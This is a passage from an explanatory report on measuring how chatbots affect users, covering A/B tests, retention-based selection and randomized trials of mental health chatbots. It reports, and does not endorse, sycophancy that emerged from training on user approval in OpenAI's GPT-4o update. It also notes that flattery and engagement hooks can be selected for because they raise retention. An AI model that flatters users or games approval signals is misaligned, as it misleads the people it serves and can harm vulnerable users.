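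### A fair coin and the wrong measure

Neither account reports any fault in the random assignment. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, HH made people more likely to approve of its answers and return the next day. A larger test would only have made the company more confident. The fault was in the measurement, because OpenAI had no metric that would get worse if the model became more sycophantic.

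The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval, and a model trained to earn approval will probably earn it in the test. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) suggest that this overlap went well beyond one update. In a passage quoted by the blogger ziyunli, they attribute much of GPT-4o's success with users to its training on user preferences, which OpenAI collected from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some employees warned that overusing these preferences could make the model unsafe.

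Thumbs-up ratings are a biased measure in other companies' data too. Meta found that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, and to skip it when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question. Nie and colleagues therefore did not train directly on predicted clicks and used them only to help choose examples. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than usual. The people who click are not a random sample of users, but the higher approval in this case is not evidence that those conversations benefited users more.

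Lambert (2025) also calls the episode a failure to measure the problem in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, but he has some sympathy for the decision. He estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them favorable, and researchers learn to trust numbers over hunches. However, OpenAI could have tested the hunch by having graders count flattering replies from HH and GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Such a test might have stopped the launch without any trial of user outcomes, though it would not have shown how many people the flattery harmed or how badly.

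### What a week of averages can miss

#### Novelty and short windows

People may use a new version more because it is new, or less because they were used to the old one. Either reaction can fade after the test ends. In the seven-week chatbot trial reported in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), messages, conversations and days of use declined in every group. A shared decline does not bias a comparison, but it means the first week is unusual. Flattery, for example, might please people in the first week and bore them by the sixth. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

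A short A/B test can underestimate how strongly users respond to a change. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of ads for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Nobody knows whether the ratio would be larger or smaller for changes to a chatbot's warmth or agreeableness.

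#### Memory carried between versions

A chatbot with memory draws on earlier conversations, many of which an older version helped to write. This matters because a model can copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation, as researchers at Meta concluded from an experiment. They hid all emojis from the reward model during training, so the model being trained could gain nothing from using them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

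A user who switches to a less sycophantic version still has a history full of flattery, which the new version may imitate. The two groups will then look more alike than they would after several months, when each user's history comes from the version being tested. A test of a flattering version can also affect the next test, because its users return to the standard version with flattering conversations in memory and may behave differently.

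Analysts could look separately at people who joined after the test began, but new users differ from long-standing ones. Live tests have an advantage over offline ones because they include the memories a model has stored about real users. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that to test this offline, a developer would have to invent personas covering every kind of user history.

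#### Averages and vulnerable users

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If a behavior change lowered the well-being of exactly these users by one standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the overall average would fall by 0.0007 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula, a test would need about 32 million people per group, each with a well-being score, to detect that drop.

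If the company compared only the vulnerable users, it would need about 16 per group, which is how many roughly 23,000 ordinary users would include. The company would have to identify them accurately from conversations before the test, because the version itself may affect who later shows signs of psychosis. Still, a planned comparison of a small group can be far more informative than a very large test of all users.

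#### Repeated looks and many metrics

Checking a dashboard every day and stopping the test as soon as the result is significant makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. If the versions don't differ, a team that checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will find a "significant" difference 14% of the time. With ten checks, this rises to 19%. To avoid this, the team can either set an end date in advance and test for significance only then, or use a stricter threshold. With five checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

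Testing many metrics causes a similar problem. With 20 independent metrics and no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of metrics, which lowers it to 0.0025. This makes sense for claims of benefit because it stops a team from announcing whichever metric happened to rise, but it makes real harm harder to detect when applied to guardrails. A company could instead apply the strict threshold only to benefits and treat a weaker sign of harm as a reason to collect more data.

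### Holdout groups and surveys

A holdout group is a small random share of users who keep the old version after everyone else gets the new one. The company can compare the groups after six months or a year. If it releases several updates in that time, the comparison measures their combined effect. This is useful because changes that each look small and harmless may cause harm together, as OpenAI suspects happened in April 2025.

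When Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept a random control group, or holdout, on a reverse chronological timeline for years. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues later used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure how much the algorithm amplified politicians' posts (*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2022). A company that had kept a similar group for its chatbot could use it to study questions that nobody had thought of when the test began.

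A holdout has drawbacks for a chatbot that it does not have for a timeline. The company must keep running an old model alongside the new one. The old model may also lack safety fixes, and it would be hard to defend leaving a group of users without better crisis handling for a year to measure its value. Holdouts are better suited to changes in tone, warmth or memory, where it is unclear which version is good for people.

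A holdout by itself only lengthens the test. If the company tracks only return visits, it will measure more precisely how often people return, but it has to ask users to learn how they are doing. Several weeks after assignment, a survey inside the product could ask a random sample of each group a few questions about loneliness or sleep. The company should also invite people who have stopped using the chatbot to take the survey, for instance by email, since they may have left because of the change.

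An A/B test could detect even small effects. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 answers per group. If 2% of people respond, the test would require nearly 2 million invitations per group, or about 4 million in all. That is about 0.4% of the 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had in March 2026. The low response rate is a bigger worry than the number of invitations, because the people who answer may not be typical users.

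Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. The survey identified where heavy use coincided with poor well-being. Asking similar questions in a randomized comparison of two versions could show whether a change in the model's behavior was responsible.

Companies may not act on the answers, though. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described one case in the Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and trained an algorithm to show fewer of the bad ones. In a test, the algorithm worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company approved a weaker version that left up more of the bad posts and did not reduce visits.

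### Does testing select for retention?

If a company repeatedly tests several versions of its chatbot and releases the one with the best retention, meaning the one that keeps the most people coming back, the chatbot will gradually acquire whatever traits bring people back. These can include useful traits, such as accuracy, and unhelpful ones, such as flattery or a habit of ending each reply with a tempting question. No engineer has to want the unhelpful traits, because they can arise by accident in one version and spread when the company chooses that version for its retention.

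Lambert reports that leading people who train chatbot behavior at AI companies do not think about retention at all. This is a good reply to the charge that OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, but not to the argument about selection, which concerns how the company chooses among versions after training them.

A better reply is that people mostly return to things that help them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. An old experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing supports measuring return visits rather than usage. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a bug that gave people very poor search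 results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to keep searching. The researchers recommended counting how often people came back instead.

A simple model shows how both sides can be right. Suppose each candidate's effect on retention is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. One comes from usefulness and varies between candidates with standard deviation u. The other, which can be called pull, comes from everything else that brings people back, and has standard deviation h. If the company releases the candidate with the best retention, the winner's pull exceeds the average candidate's by:

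**expected gain in pull = m × h² / √(u² + h²)**

Here m is the expected value of the largest of several standard normal draws, about 1.16 for five candidates. If the candidates differ equally in usefulness and pull, the winner gains 0.82 standard deviations of each. If they differ three times as much in usefulness as in pull, the winner gains 1.10 standard deviations of usefulness and only 0.37 of pull. So retention is a reasonable guide when candidates differ a lot in usefulness. It is a worse guide when they are about equally useful and differ mainly in personality, as they do in a test of a behavior change.

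The model doesn't include guardrails, such as rejecting sycophantic candidates before the A/B test, which would reduce h. In the model, pull is also neither good nor bad for users, though coming back every day may itself harm someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot.

Public statements suggest that retention and engagement still matter a lot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. The linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann cites the Journal's reporting that Altman called for "better use of user signals" that December.

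In BG2Pod's interview *ChatGPT* (2026), the host asked Turley to divide 100 points among ChatGPT's metrics. Turley put them all on long-term retention, reasoning that people who still come back after three months must be getting their problems solved. Three months is a much better test than a week, and users may well have tired of flattery by then, but emotional dependence may still keep them coming back. Turley had also said that the true measure of success is whether ChatGPT helps people do what they came to do, but described no way to measure that.

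At xAI, Elon Musk championed a cruder metric, "user active seconds," which tracks how long people talk with the chatbot, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Meta has disclosed the most about its tests, and its stated goal was to increase engagement. It used A/B results to choose training methods as well as finished versions, and it replaced one reinforcement learning method with another after a 1.52% lift in breadth. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Meta also adjusted its training data along the way, so selection by A/B test alone cannot account for these changes. People may prefer a cheerful character that doesn't lecture them, and it may even be good for them, but Meta's two main metrics don't measure whether it is.

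## Trials of mental health chatbots and what they are compared with

Researchers who test mental health chatbots usually ask participants about their symptoms, which companies seldom do in A/B tests. They have run dozens of randomized trials, nearly all of them access trials. The conclusions each trial supports about the chatbot depend on the comparator, meaning whatever the control group received.

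### How researchers build a trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019. It is generative, meaning a language model writes its replies, whereas most older mental health chatbots select from replies that people wrote in advance. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a trial of Therabot in NEJM AI in March 2025. The trial's design is typical of the field. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes it as the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot.

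The Dartmouth team recruited adults through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms, according to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the team's own center, CTBH. To be eligible, people needed to have clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or be at high risk of an eating disorder. Participants then filled in questionnaires to provide a baseline for measuring later change.

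The team sorted the 210 eligible people by condition, then randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. This sorting, called stratification, keeps the mix of conditions similar in both groups. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Both groups repeated the questionnaires at four and eight weeks.

A trial of a chatbot also needs safety monitoring, because neither the participants' messages nor a generative model's replies are fixed in advance. Dartmouth staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a chatbot monitored by trained staff, so a company that released the same software without the staff would be offering something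 the trial had not tested.

### Where the 51% figure comes from

Dartmouth announced that people with depression experienced a 51% average reduction in symptoms. According to a caption on the same page, this figure is for Therabot users after eight weeks. It therefore compares people in one group with themselves two months earlier, though many readers will have taken it as the effect of the chatbot.

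The waitlist group also improved. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports how much each group's average score fell on a 27-point depression questionnaire.

| Time since baseline | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

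The effect of being offered Therabot is the between-group difference:

**effect = change in the chatbot group − change in the control group**

Therabot users' scores fell by 7.93 points, a published reduction of 51%, which implies a starting score of about 15.5. A waitlist group with the same starting score would have improved by 27% without the chatbot. Therabot therefore accounts for 24 percentage points of the improvement, a little less than half of the published 51%.

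People on a waitlist improve for several reasons. Many join a trial when they feel unusually bad, and extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). Some depression lifts without treatment. About 27% of the participants were also receiving medication or psychotherapy. These reasons apply equally to the people who got Therabot, so researchers subtract the control group's change from theirs.

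A difference of 3.7 points is still a substantial benefit. The effects on the other conditions were also large, though imprecisely estimated. At four weeks, Therabot users had improved more than the waitlist group by d = 0.84 on anxiety (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) and by d = 0.82 on concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37). By eight weeks, these differences had fallen to 0.79 and 0.63.

Jacobson, the senior author, called Therabot's results comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy with a human therapist. The trial alone cannot support that claim, because no group in it received such therapy. The claim depends on comparing Therabot's results with those of other trials, whose participants may have differed in how ill they were or how likely they were to recover without help.

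### What the control group receives

#### A waitlist

A trial that compares a chatbot with a waitlist measures the combined effect of everything that only the chatbot group received. For Therabot, this included daily prompts, a reason to reflect on one's mood, contact with staff after a worrying message, and the belief that help had arrived, as well as the therapeutic techniques. In a letter published by MindSite News as *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, which promotes psychotherapy, objected that the study compared Therabot with a group that did nothing and that Therabot's developer had conducted it.

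A waitlist is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to people who would otherwise get no help. Jacobson says the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider. But someone on a waitlist today can use ChatGPT, so doing nothing is a less realistic alternative than it was when researchers began testing therapy chatbots.

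#### Attention or information

Researchers can instead give the control group something to read or do. This controls for some of the time, attention and information that come with a chatbot, which helps isolate the effect of delivering the material through conversation. In an early trial, students who used the scripted chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved more on depression than students who received only information (d of about 0.44), according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

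A much larger trial found no advantage for a chatbot over wellness websites. Foran (2024), in *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program*, tested Zenny, a scripted chatbot that teaches well-being skills over WhatsApp. The trial offered Zenny to 949 US adults and gave 396 others links to three free websites. Most of the 1,345 participants had responded to Facebook ads. After about a month, average well-being on a 100-point scale had risen by 5.9 points in the Zenny group and 5.4 points in the website group. Without a control group, Foran could have credited Zenny with a 14% improvement.

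Adjusted for baseline scores, Zenny's advantage was about 0.2 points, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, of −2.9 to 3.2 points (roughly −0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations). Any average benefit of offering Zenny rather than the websites was therefore probably small, although only about 40% of those offered it used it in the first 30 days.

Foran concluded that the chatbot was as effective as the websites, which would also be true if neither had any effect. People who respond to an ad about well-being may be at a low point and improve anyway, and the trial had no untreated group to test for this. Foran recommends that future studies include one.

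#### Another active program or another chatbot

Comparing a mental health chatbot with another active program is even more demanding, because the control group gets something that may work just as well. When that program is a general-purpose chatbot, the trial tests whether people need a specialized product.

ChatMind is a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, in which a therapist helps someone find a small step that would improve their situation. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared it with both ChatGPT and no intervention. The analysis included 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, 44 were to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, and 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, treating it as a therapy chatbot. The other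 43 only answered questionnaires.

On the same depression questionnaire that the Dartmouth team used, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more than the group with no intervention, and ChatGPT users by 2.47 points more. If the researchers had left out ChatGPT, they could have credited the benefit to ChatMind's structured method. However, the groups showed no significant differences in anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

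The table expresses these results as standardized effects, with positive numbers favoring the chatbot named on the left.

| Chatbot | Comparator | Outcome | Effect (d) and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | Anxiety, 4 weeks | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) |
| ChatMind | No intervention | Depression, 3 weeks | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| Zenny | Wellness websites | Well-being, about 1 month | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.15) |
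| ChatMind | ChatGPT | Depression, 3 weeks | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |

The comparators alone cannot explain the decline, because the chatbots and their users also differed. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms, while Zenny was a scripted program for the general public. The two ChatMind rows make a fairer comparison because they come from one trial, with the same chatbot and outcome.

ChatMind's interval against ChatGPT, though, is so wide that ChatMind could be better by nearly half a standard deviation or worse by almost as much. As with guardrail metrics, researchers can claim that one program is as good as another only if the whole interval stays within a limit set in advance, called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 0.2, Zenny would have met this standard against the websites, but ChatMind would not have met it against ChatGPT.

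Kuta and colleagues described their study as a pilot and did not design it to answer this question. Their power calculation assumed an effect size of 1.24, based on a trial of therapy with human therapists. By the sample-size formula, detecting an effect size of 0.1 between two chatbots requires 1,570 people per group.

### Expectations and blinding

In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one, so participants are blinded (they do not know which treatment they are getting) and both groups have equal reason to expect an improvement. But people talking to a chatbot know that they are using one. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, a meta-analysis of ten trials, notes that participants must also give informed consent, so they usually learn what the researchers are testing.

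Expectations can distort the results in both groups. Someone given a promising app may feel more hopeful, which could ease their depression. They may also report more improvement than they feel because they want the app to succeed. Someone on a waitlist may feel let down, or may put off other ways of getting better because help is coming. Each of these reactions makes the chatbot look better. Blinding the researchers doesn't remove these effects, because participants usually rate their own symptoms on a questionnaire.

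The ChatMind trial was especially open to this problem. Participants knew which group they were in, and most already viewed AI therapy favorably. Some joined through VOS, a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company. Everyone was promised access to ChatMind afterward, so the group with no intervention was on a waiting list for it. The similar gains with ChatMind and ChatGPT could mean that talking through a problem with any capable chatbot helps, or they could reflect both groups' expectation of feeling better.

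Researchers can separate these explanations more easily when everyone gets a chatbot. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a commentary on the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, argues that comparison with a waitlist could not separate the effect of a personal, emotionally meaningful conversation from the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. It suggests using impersonal conversations with the same chatbot as a placebo. Novelty and time would then be the same across groups, though people hoping for emotional support might notice that they were not getting it.

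A trial that compares two versions of one program can come closer to proper blinding. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (2026), Sekizawa and colleagues randomized 1,187 Japanese adults to a six-week online course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waitlist. In the AI version, an animated character responded to people's written exercises with sympathy and advice, while the other version gave neutral replies such as "Uh-huh." The researchers told both groups taking the course only that it used "the latest technology." They wanted to know whether AI feedback has a benefit of its own or acts as an "active placebo" by raising people's expectations.

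The odds of doing the exercises each week were 23% higher for people with the AI version. But average depression scores did not differ significantly between any of the three groups after seven weeks or three months later. A company that ran an A/B test and measured only participation would have judged the feedback a success.

The result does not rule out a modest benefit. Even with no dropout, a trial with about 400 people per group can detect only differences of roughly 0.20 standard deviations or more, and So and colleagues expected a difference of just 0.10 between the two courses. Also, the language system was a module trained on earlier users' exercises, not a chatbot that can hold an open conversation.

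In an exploratory analysis of people who had completed at least half the sessions, a smaller share of the AI version's users than of the control group scored above the cutoff for probable depression three months after the course. The course without AI showed no significant difference from the control group. However, the feedback affected who kept going, so the groups in this analysis were no longer formed by chance.

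The researchers also attributed the higher participation mainly to sympathy. People who received a sympathetic message in the first week had ten times the odds of taking part later, while advice made no significant difference. But the messages were replies to people's exercises, so anyone who skipped the first week's exercise got none. The trial randomized sympathy and advice together, so it could not separate their effects.

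### The evidence from 39 trials

Sohn, Ha and colleagues combined the results of 39 randomized trials in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms* (2026). They measured effects with Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.31 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) and anxiety by 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) compared with control groups of all kinds.

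The intervals understate the uncertainty in these averages. The reviewers rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. They also found signs that unfavorable results on depression may be missing from the literature, although the test for this is less accurate when results vary as much as they did here. About 85% of the variation between the depression trials was beyond what chance would produce, so few chatbots may have an effect close to the average of 0.31.

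Part of that variation could come from differences in what the chatbots were compared with. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, lists the comparators in a different meta-analysis of 18 trials. Five trials compared a chatbot with a waitlist, two with no treatment, five with books, two with usual care, and the other four with an internet source, information, virtual reality therapy or daily mood ratings. The combined effect on depression, 0.26, is therefore an average of effects measured against different comparators.

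Sohn and colleagues checked whether the effect depended on the comparator by grouping trials according to whether the control group received a waitlist or assessment only, information or attention, or another active program. They found no significant difference between these groups and put the separate estimates in a supplement. This is only weak evidence that comparators don't matter. The reviewers could not randomize trials to comparators, so trials with stronger comparators may also have had sicker participants or better chatbots. With 38 trials of very uneven quality, they could easily have missed a real difference.

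Sohn and colleagues found that the effect on depression depended on who took part. It was 0.64 in people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people with neither, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. People with few symptoms have little room to improve, which is a simpler explanation than the partial one the paper suggests, regression to the mean. In a randomized trial, regression to the mean should affect the chatbot and control groups equally, so it should not widen the gap between them. The small effect in people without symptoms matters for general-purpose chatbots because most of their users did not come for treatment. Detecting an effect of 0.07 would take about 3,200 people per group.

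The reviewers found little information on harm. In 23 of the 39 trials, researchers reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events, so a reader cannot tell whether no harm occurred or the researchers did not check for it.

Evidence on modern chatbots is especially thin. Only eight of the 39 trials tested a generative chatbot, and their combined effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were so few. Hua and colleagues (2025) reviewed 160 studies of mental health chatbots in *Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots from rule-based systems to large language models*. Only 16% of the studies of chatbots built on large language models tested whether the chatbot improved people's mental health. Most of the rest were early checks of things like whether the chatbot gave suitable answers.

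### From access to a single behavior

The Therabot trial gives good reason to think that the chatbot, with staff reading its replies, is better for people with clinical symptoms than four to eight weeks of waiting. But if its developers wanted to make Therabot less reassuring, the trial wouldn't show whether reassurance had produced some of the 3.7-point benefit, had no effect or made the benefit smaller, because the researchers offered all 106 users the same chatbot.

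An access trial that finds no effect is no more informative about individual behaviors than one that finds an effect. A chatbot could help people with good advice and harm them with flattery, and these effects could cancel out. Removing the flattery would then make people better off, even though the trial found no effect.

Comparing a chatbot with another chatbot instead of a waitlist is not enough to isolate the effect of one behavior. ChatMind and ChatGPT differed in their therapeutic approach, session structure and apps, and ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code before starting. Even if one had clearly done better, the researchers could not have said which difference was responsible. ChatGPT users in that trial also talked mostly to the version of GPT-4o available between November 2024 and February 2025, before the sycophantic update in April.

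A developer might try to get around this by testing the old version against a waitlist in one trial and the new version against a waitlist in another, then subtracting the results. This is inefficient. A direct comparison of the versions has the standard error used in the sample-size formula, √(2/n). In the indirect comparison, the uncertainty of both trials adds up:

**standard error = √(2/n + 2/n) = √(4/n)**

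An indirect comparison needs four times as many participants as a direct one to reach the same precision, because it has four groups instead of two and each group must be twice as large. For an effect of 0.2, that means about 3,100 participants instead of 790.

Comparing two chatbots' results could still mislead if their trials recruited different people. After four weeks, Therabot's users had improved by 3.5 points more than its waitlist group. After three weeks, ChatMind's users had improved by 2.7 points more than people who received no intervention. The 0.8-point difference doesn't show that Therabot is the better chatbot, because its users had clinical symptoms and therefore more room to improve.

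Access trials are more useful to a developer for planning. They show how much people's symptoms vary and how much they improve without a chatbot. They also help identify who is ill enough for a change in the chatbot to make a measurable difference. The developer can then recruit those people, give them all a chatbot and vary only how much reassurance it gives. Participants don't have to be told which version they have, so the trial can avoid much of the expectation problem that a waitlist creates.

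## Outcome measures: what counts as being better off

A developer that randomly assigns people to either a more reassuring or a less reassuring chatbot still has to decide how to measure which group ends up better off. One version can do better on some measures and the same or worse on others.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

People may like a chatbot, feel better after talking to it, and grow attached to it without having fewer symptoms or a better life outside the chat. Kirk and colleagues measured all five of these outcomes in their four-week trial of warm and cold versions of one model.

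| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Warm versions compared with cold ones (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the chatbot | Rating from "dislike" to "like" after each chat | 5.4 points higher out of 100 (3.4 to 7.5) |
| Mood after a chat | Mood ratings before and after each chat on emotional topics | 2.5 points better (1.4 to 3.7) |
| Bond with the chatbot | Weekly agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | 6.0 points higher out of 100 |
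| Symptoms | Questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being before and after the month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Life outside the chat | Questionnaires on loneliness and social contact before and after the month | 0.04 standard deviations better (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A company that measured only liking and mood would have chosen a warm version. But the results for symptoms and social life give no reason to expect that a warm version would make users healthier, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks.

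The bond is the hardest of the five to judge, because missing someone can also be part of a good friendship. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance partly by asking whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week, and a more useful assistant would also raise that score. A stronger bond is more worrying if people's symptoms and social lives stay the same or get worse.

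Feeling less lonely is different from seeing more people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks with ChatGPT but socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, may have caused both changes. Still, a company that asked only about loneliness would have reported an improvement and missed the drop in socializing.

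### The main questionnaires

Researchers who run chatbot trials use many of the same questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Subject | Sample item or content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 0 to 27, higher is worse |
| GAD-7 | Anxiety | "Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge" | 0 to 21, higher is worse |
| WHO-5 | Well-being | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0 to 100, higher is better |
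| ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | Loneliness | "I lack companionship" | 1 to 4, higher is worse |
| Affective Dependence Scale (craving items, adapted) | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Needing the chatbot and being distressed without it | 1 to 5, higher is worse |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Compulsive use | Excessive use that disrupts other parts of life | 1 to 5, higher is worse |

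The PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHO-5 cover the past two weeks, so if a company surveys people one week after changing its chatbot, half of the period they describe came before the change. On the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, people rate how often each problem has bothered them, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). On the WHO-5, they rate five positive statements from 0 to 5 (Psychiatric Research Unit, Frederiksborg General Hospital, *WHO (Five) Well-Being Index*, 1998), and the total is then multiplied by four (TAO Connect's scoring guide, *WHO-5 Well-Being Index*).

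To validate a questionnaire, researchers check its scores against a measure they trust more. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, compared 580 primary care patients' scores on a depression questionnaire with telephone interviews by mental health professionals who had not seen the scores. A score of 10 or more identified 88% of the patients with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. But most patients did not have major depression, so only 36 of the 103 who scored at least 10 had it, while 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had neither. A company that surveys its users therefore shouldn't count everyone who scores 10 or more as depressed.

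The questionnaires about chatbots have had much less testing. Fang and colleagues took their dependence questions from a scale about dependence on other people and reworded them to refer to a chatbot. Even if the original scale works well, the reworded version may not. The 2024 validation of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale was published as a preliminary report.

### Measuring people who are mostly well

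Kroenke and colleagues developed the PHQ-9 for clinics, where many people have symptoms, but most chatbot users are not patients. Kliem, Sachser and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9*, gave it to a representative sample of 2,519 people in Germany. Of these, 41% scored 0, 79% scored 4 or less, and only 6% scored 10 or more.

The average score, calculated from the published distribution, was about 2.7, so a chatbot that cured all depression in this population would lower it by about 2.7 points. That is less than the 3.7-point advantage Therabot had over a waitlist among people with clinical symptoms.

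Scores can still get worse from this floor, so a questionnaire that is poor at showing benefit in healthy people can still be useful for detecting harm. The same is true of the scales for dependence and problematic use. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants averaged 1.45 on dependence after a week with ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 0.73. The lowest possible score is 1, so even a version that eliminated dependence could improve the average by only 0.6 standard deviations. Questions about milder feelings leave more room for change in both directions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, agreement with the statement about feeling sad when the week's conversations ended averaged between 42 and 50 out of 100.

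The WHO-5 may suit general users better than the PHQ-9 because it asks how often people feel well, and few feel well all the time. In ARK's *World Health Organization Well-Being Index (WHO-5)* (2025), a survey of young people, the average score was 46.7 out of 100. In *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index*, Kliem, Lohmann and colleagues (2025) tested the index on a representative sample of German adults.

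### How a chatbot can change the answers

All of these questionnaires depend on people describing themselves accurately, but some forget how they felt ten days ago, and some will not admit that they need a chatbot. In a behavior trial, much of this error has little effect on the comparison. If people in both groups understate their dependence by the same amount, the difference between the groups stays the same.

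Measurement error is a more serious problem when the behavior being tested causes it. One PHQ-9 item covers feeling bad about yourself, or that you are a failure or have let your family down. A flattering chatbot might persuade people that they have done nothing wrong. If half of its users lowered their answer to this item by one point, the group's average score would fall by half a point, even with no change in sleep, appetite or energy.

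Whether that is a bias depends on the person. Someone who blames themselves for everything may really be better off, while someone who is neglecting their children may only have stopped noticing the problem. The error could also go the other way if a chatbot treats every complaint as serious and leads people to report more symptoms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would class such errors as construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that scores change for reasons unrelated to what the researchers want to measure.

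This effect of flattery is a conjecture, but there is evidence that a chatbot's manner can distort people's answers to a factual question. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations. Among people whose chatbot had no memory of them, those with warm versions gave ratings 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale.

Researchers can look for such distortion by reporting results for each question separately. If a flattering version improves scores only on the question about self-worth, readers should be cautious about calling it a treatment for depression. Researchers could also ask a partner or friend how the participant is doing, or have participants interviewed by a clinician who doesn't know which version they used. An interview only partly solves the problem, because the clinician still relies mostly on what the participant says.

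### The smallest difference that matters

The smallest important difference is the smallest change in a score that patients would notice or consider worthwhile. Researchers usually estimate it by asking patients whether they feel better and comparing their answers with the change in their scores.

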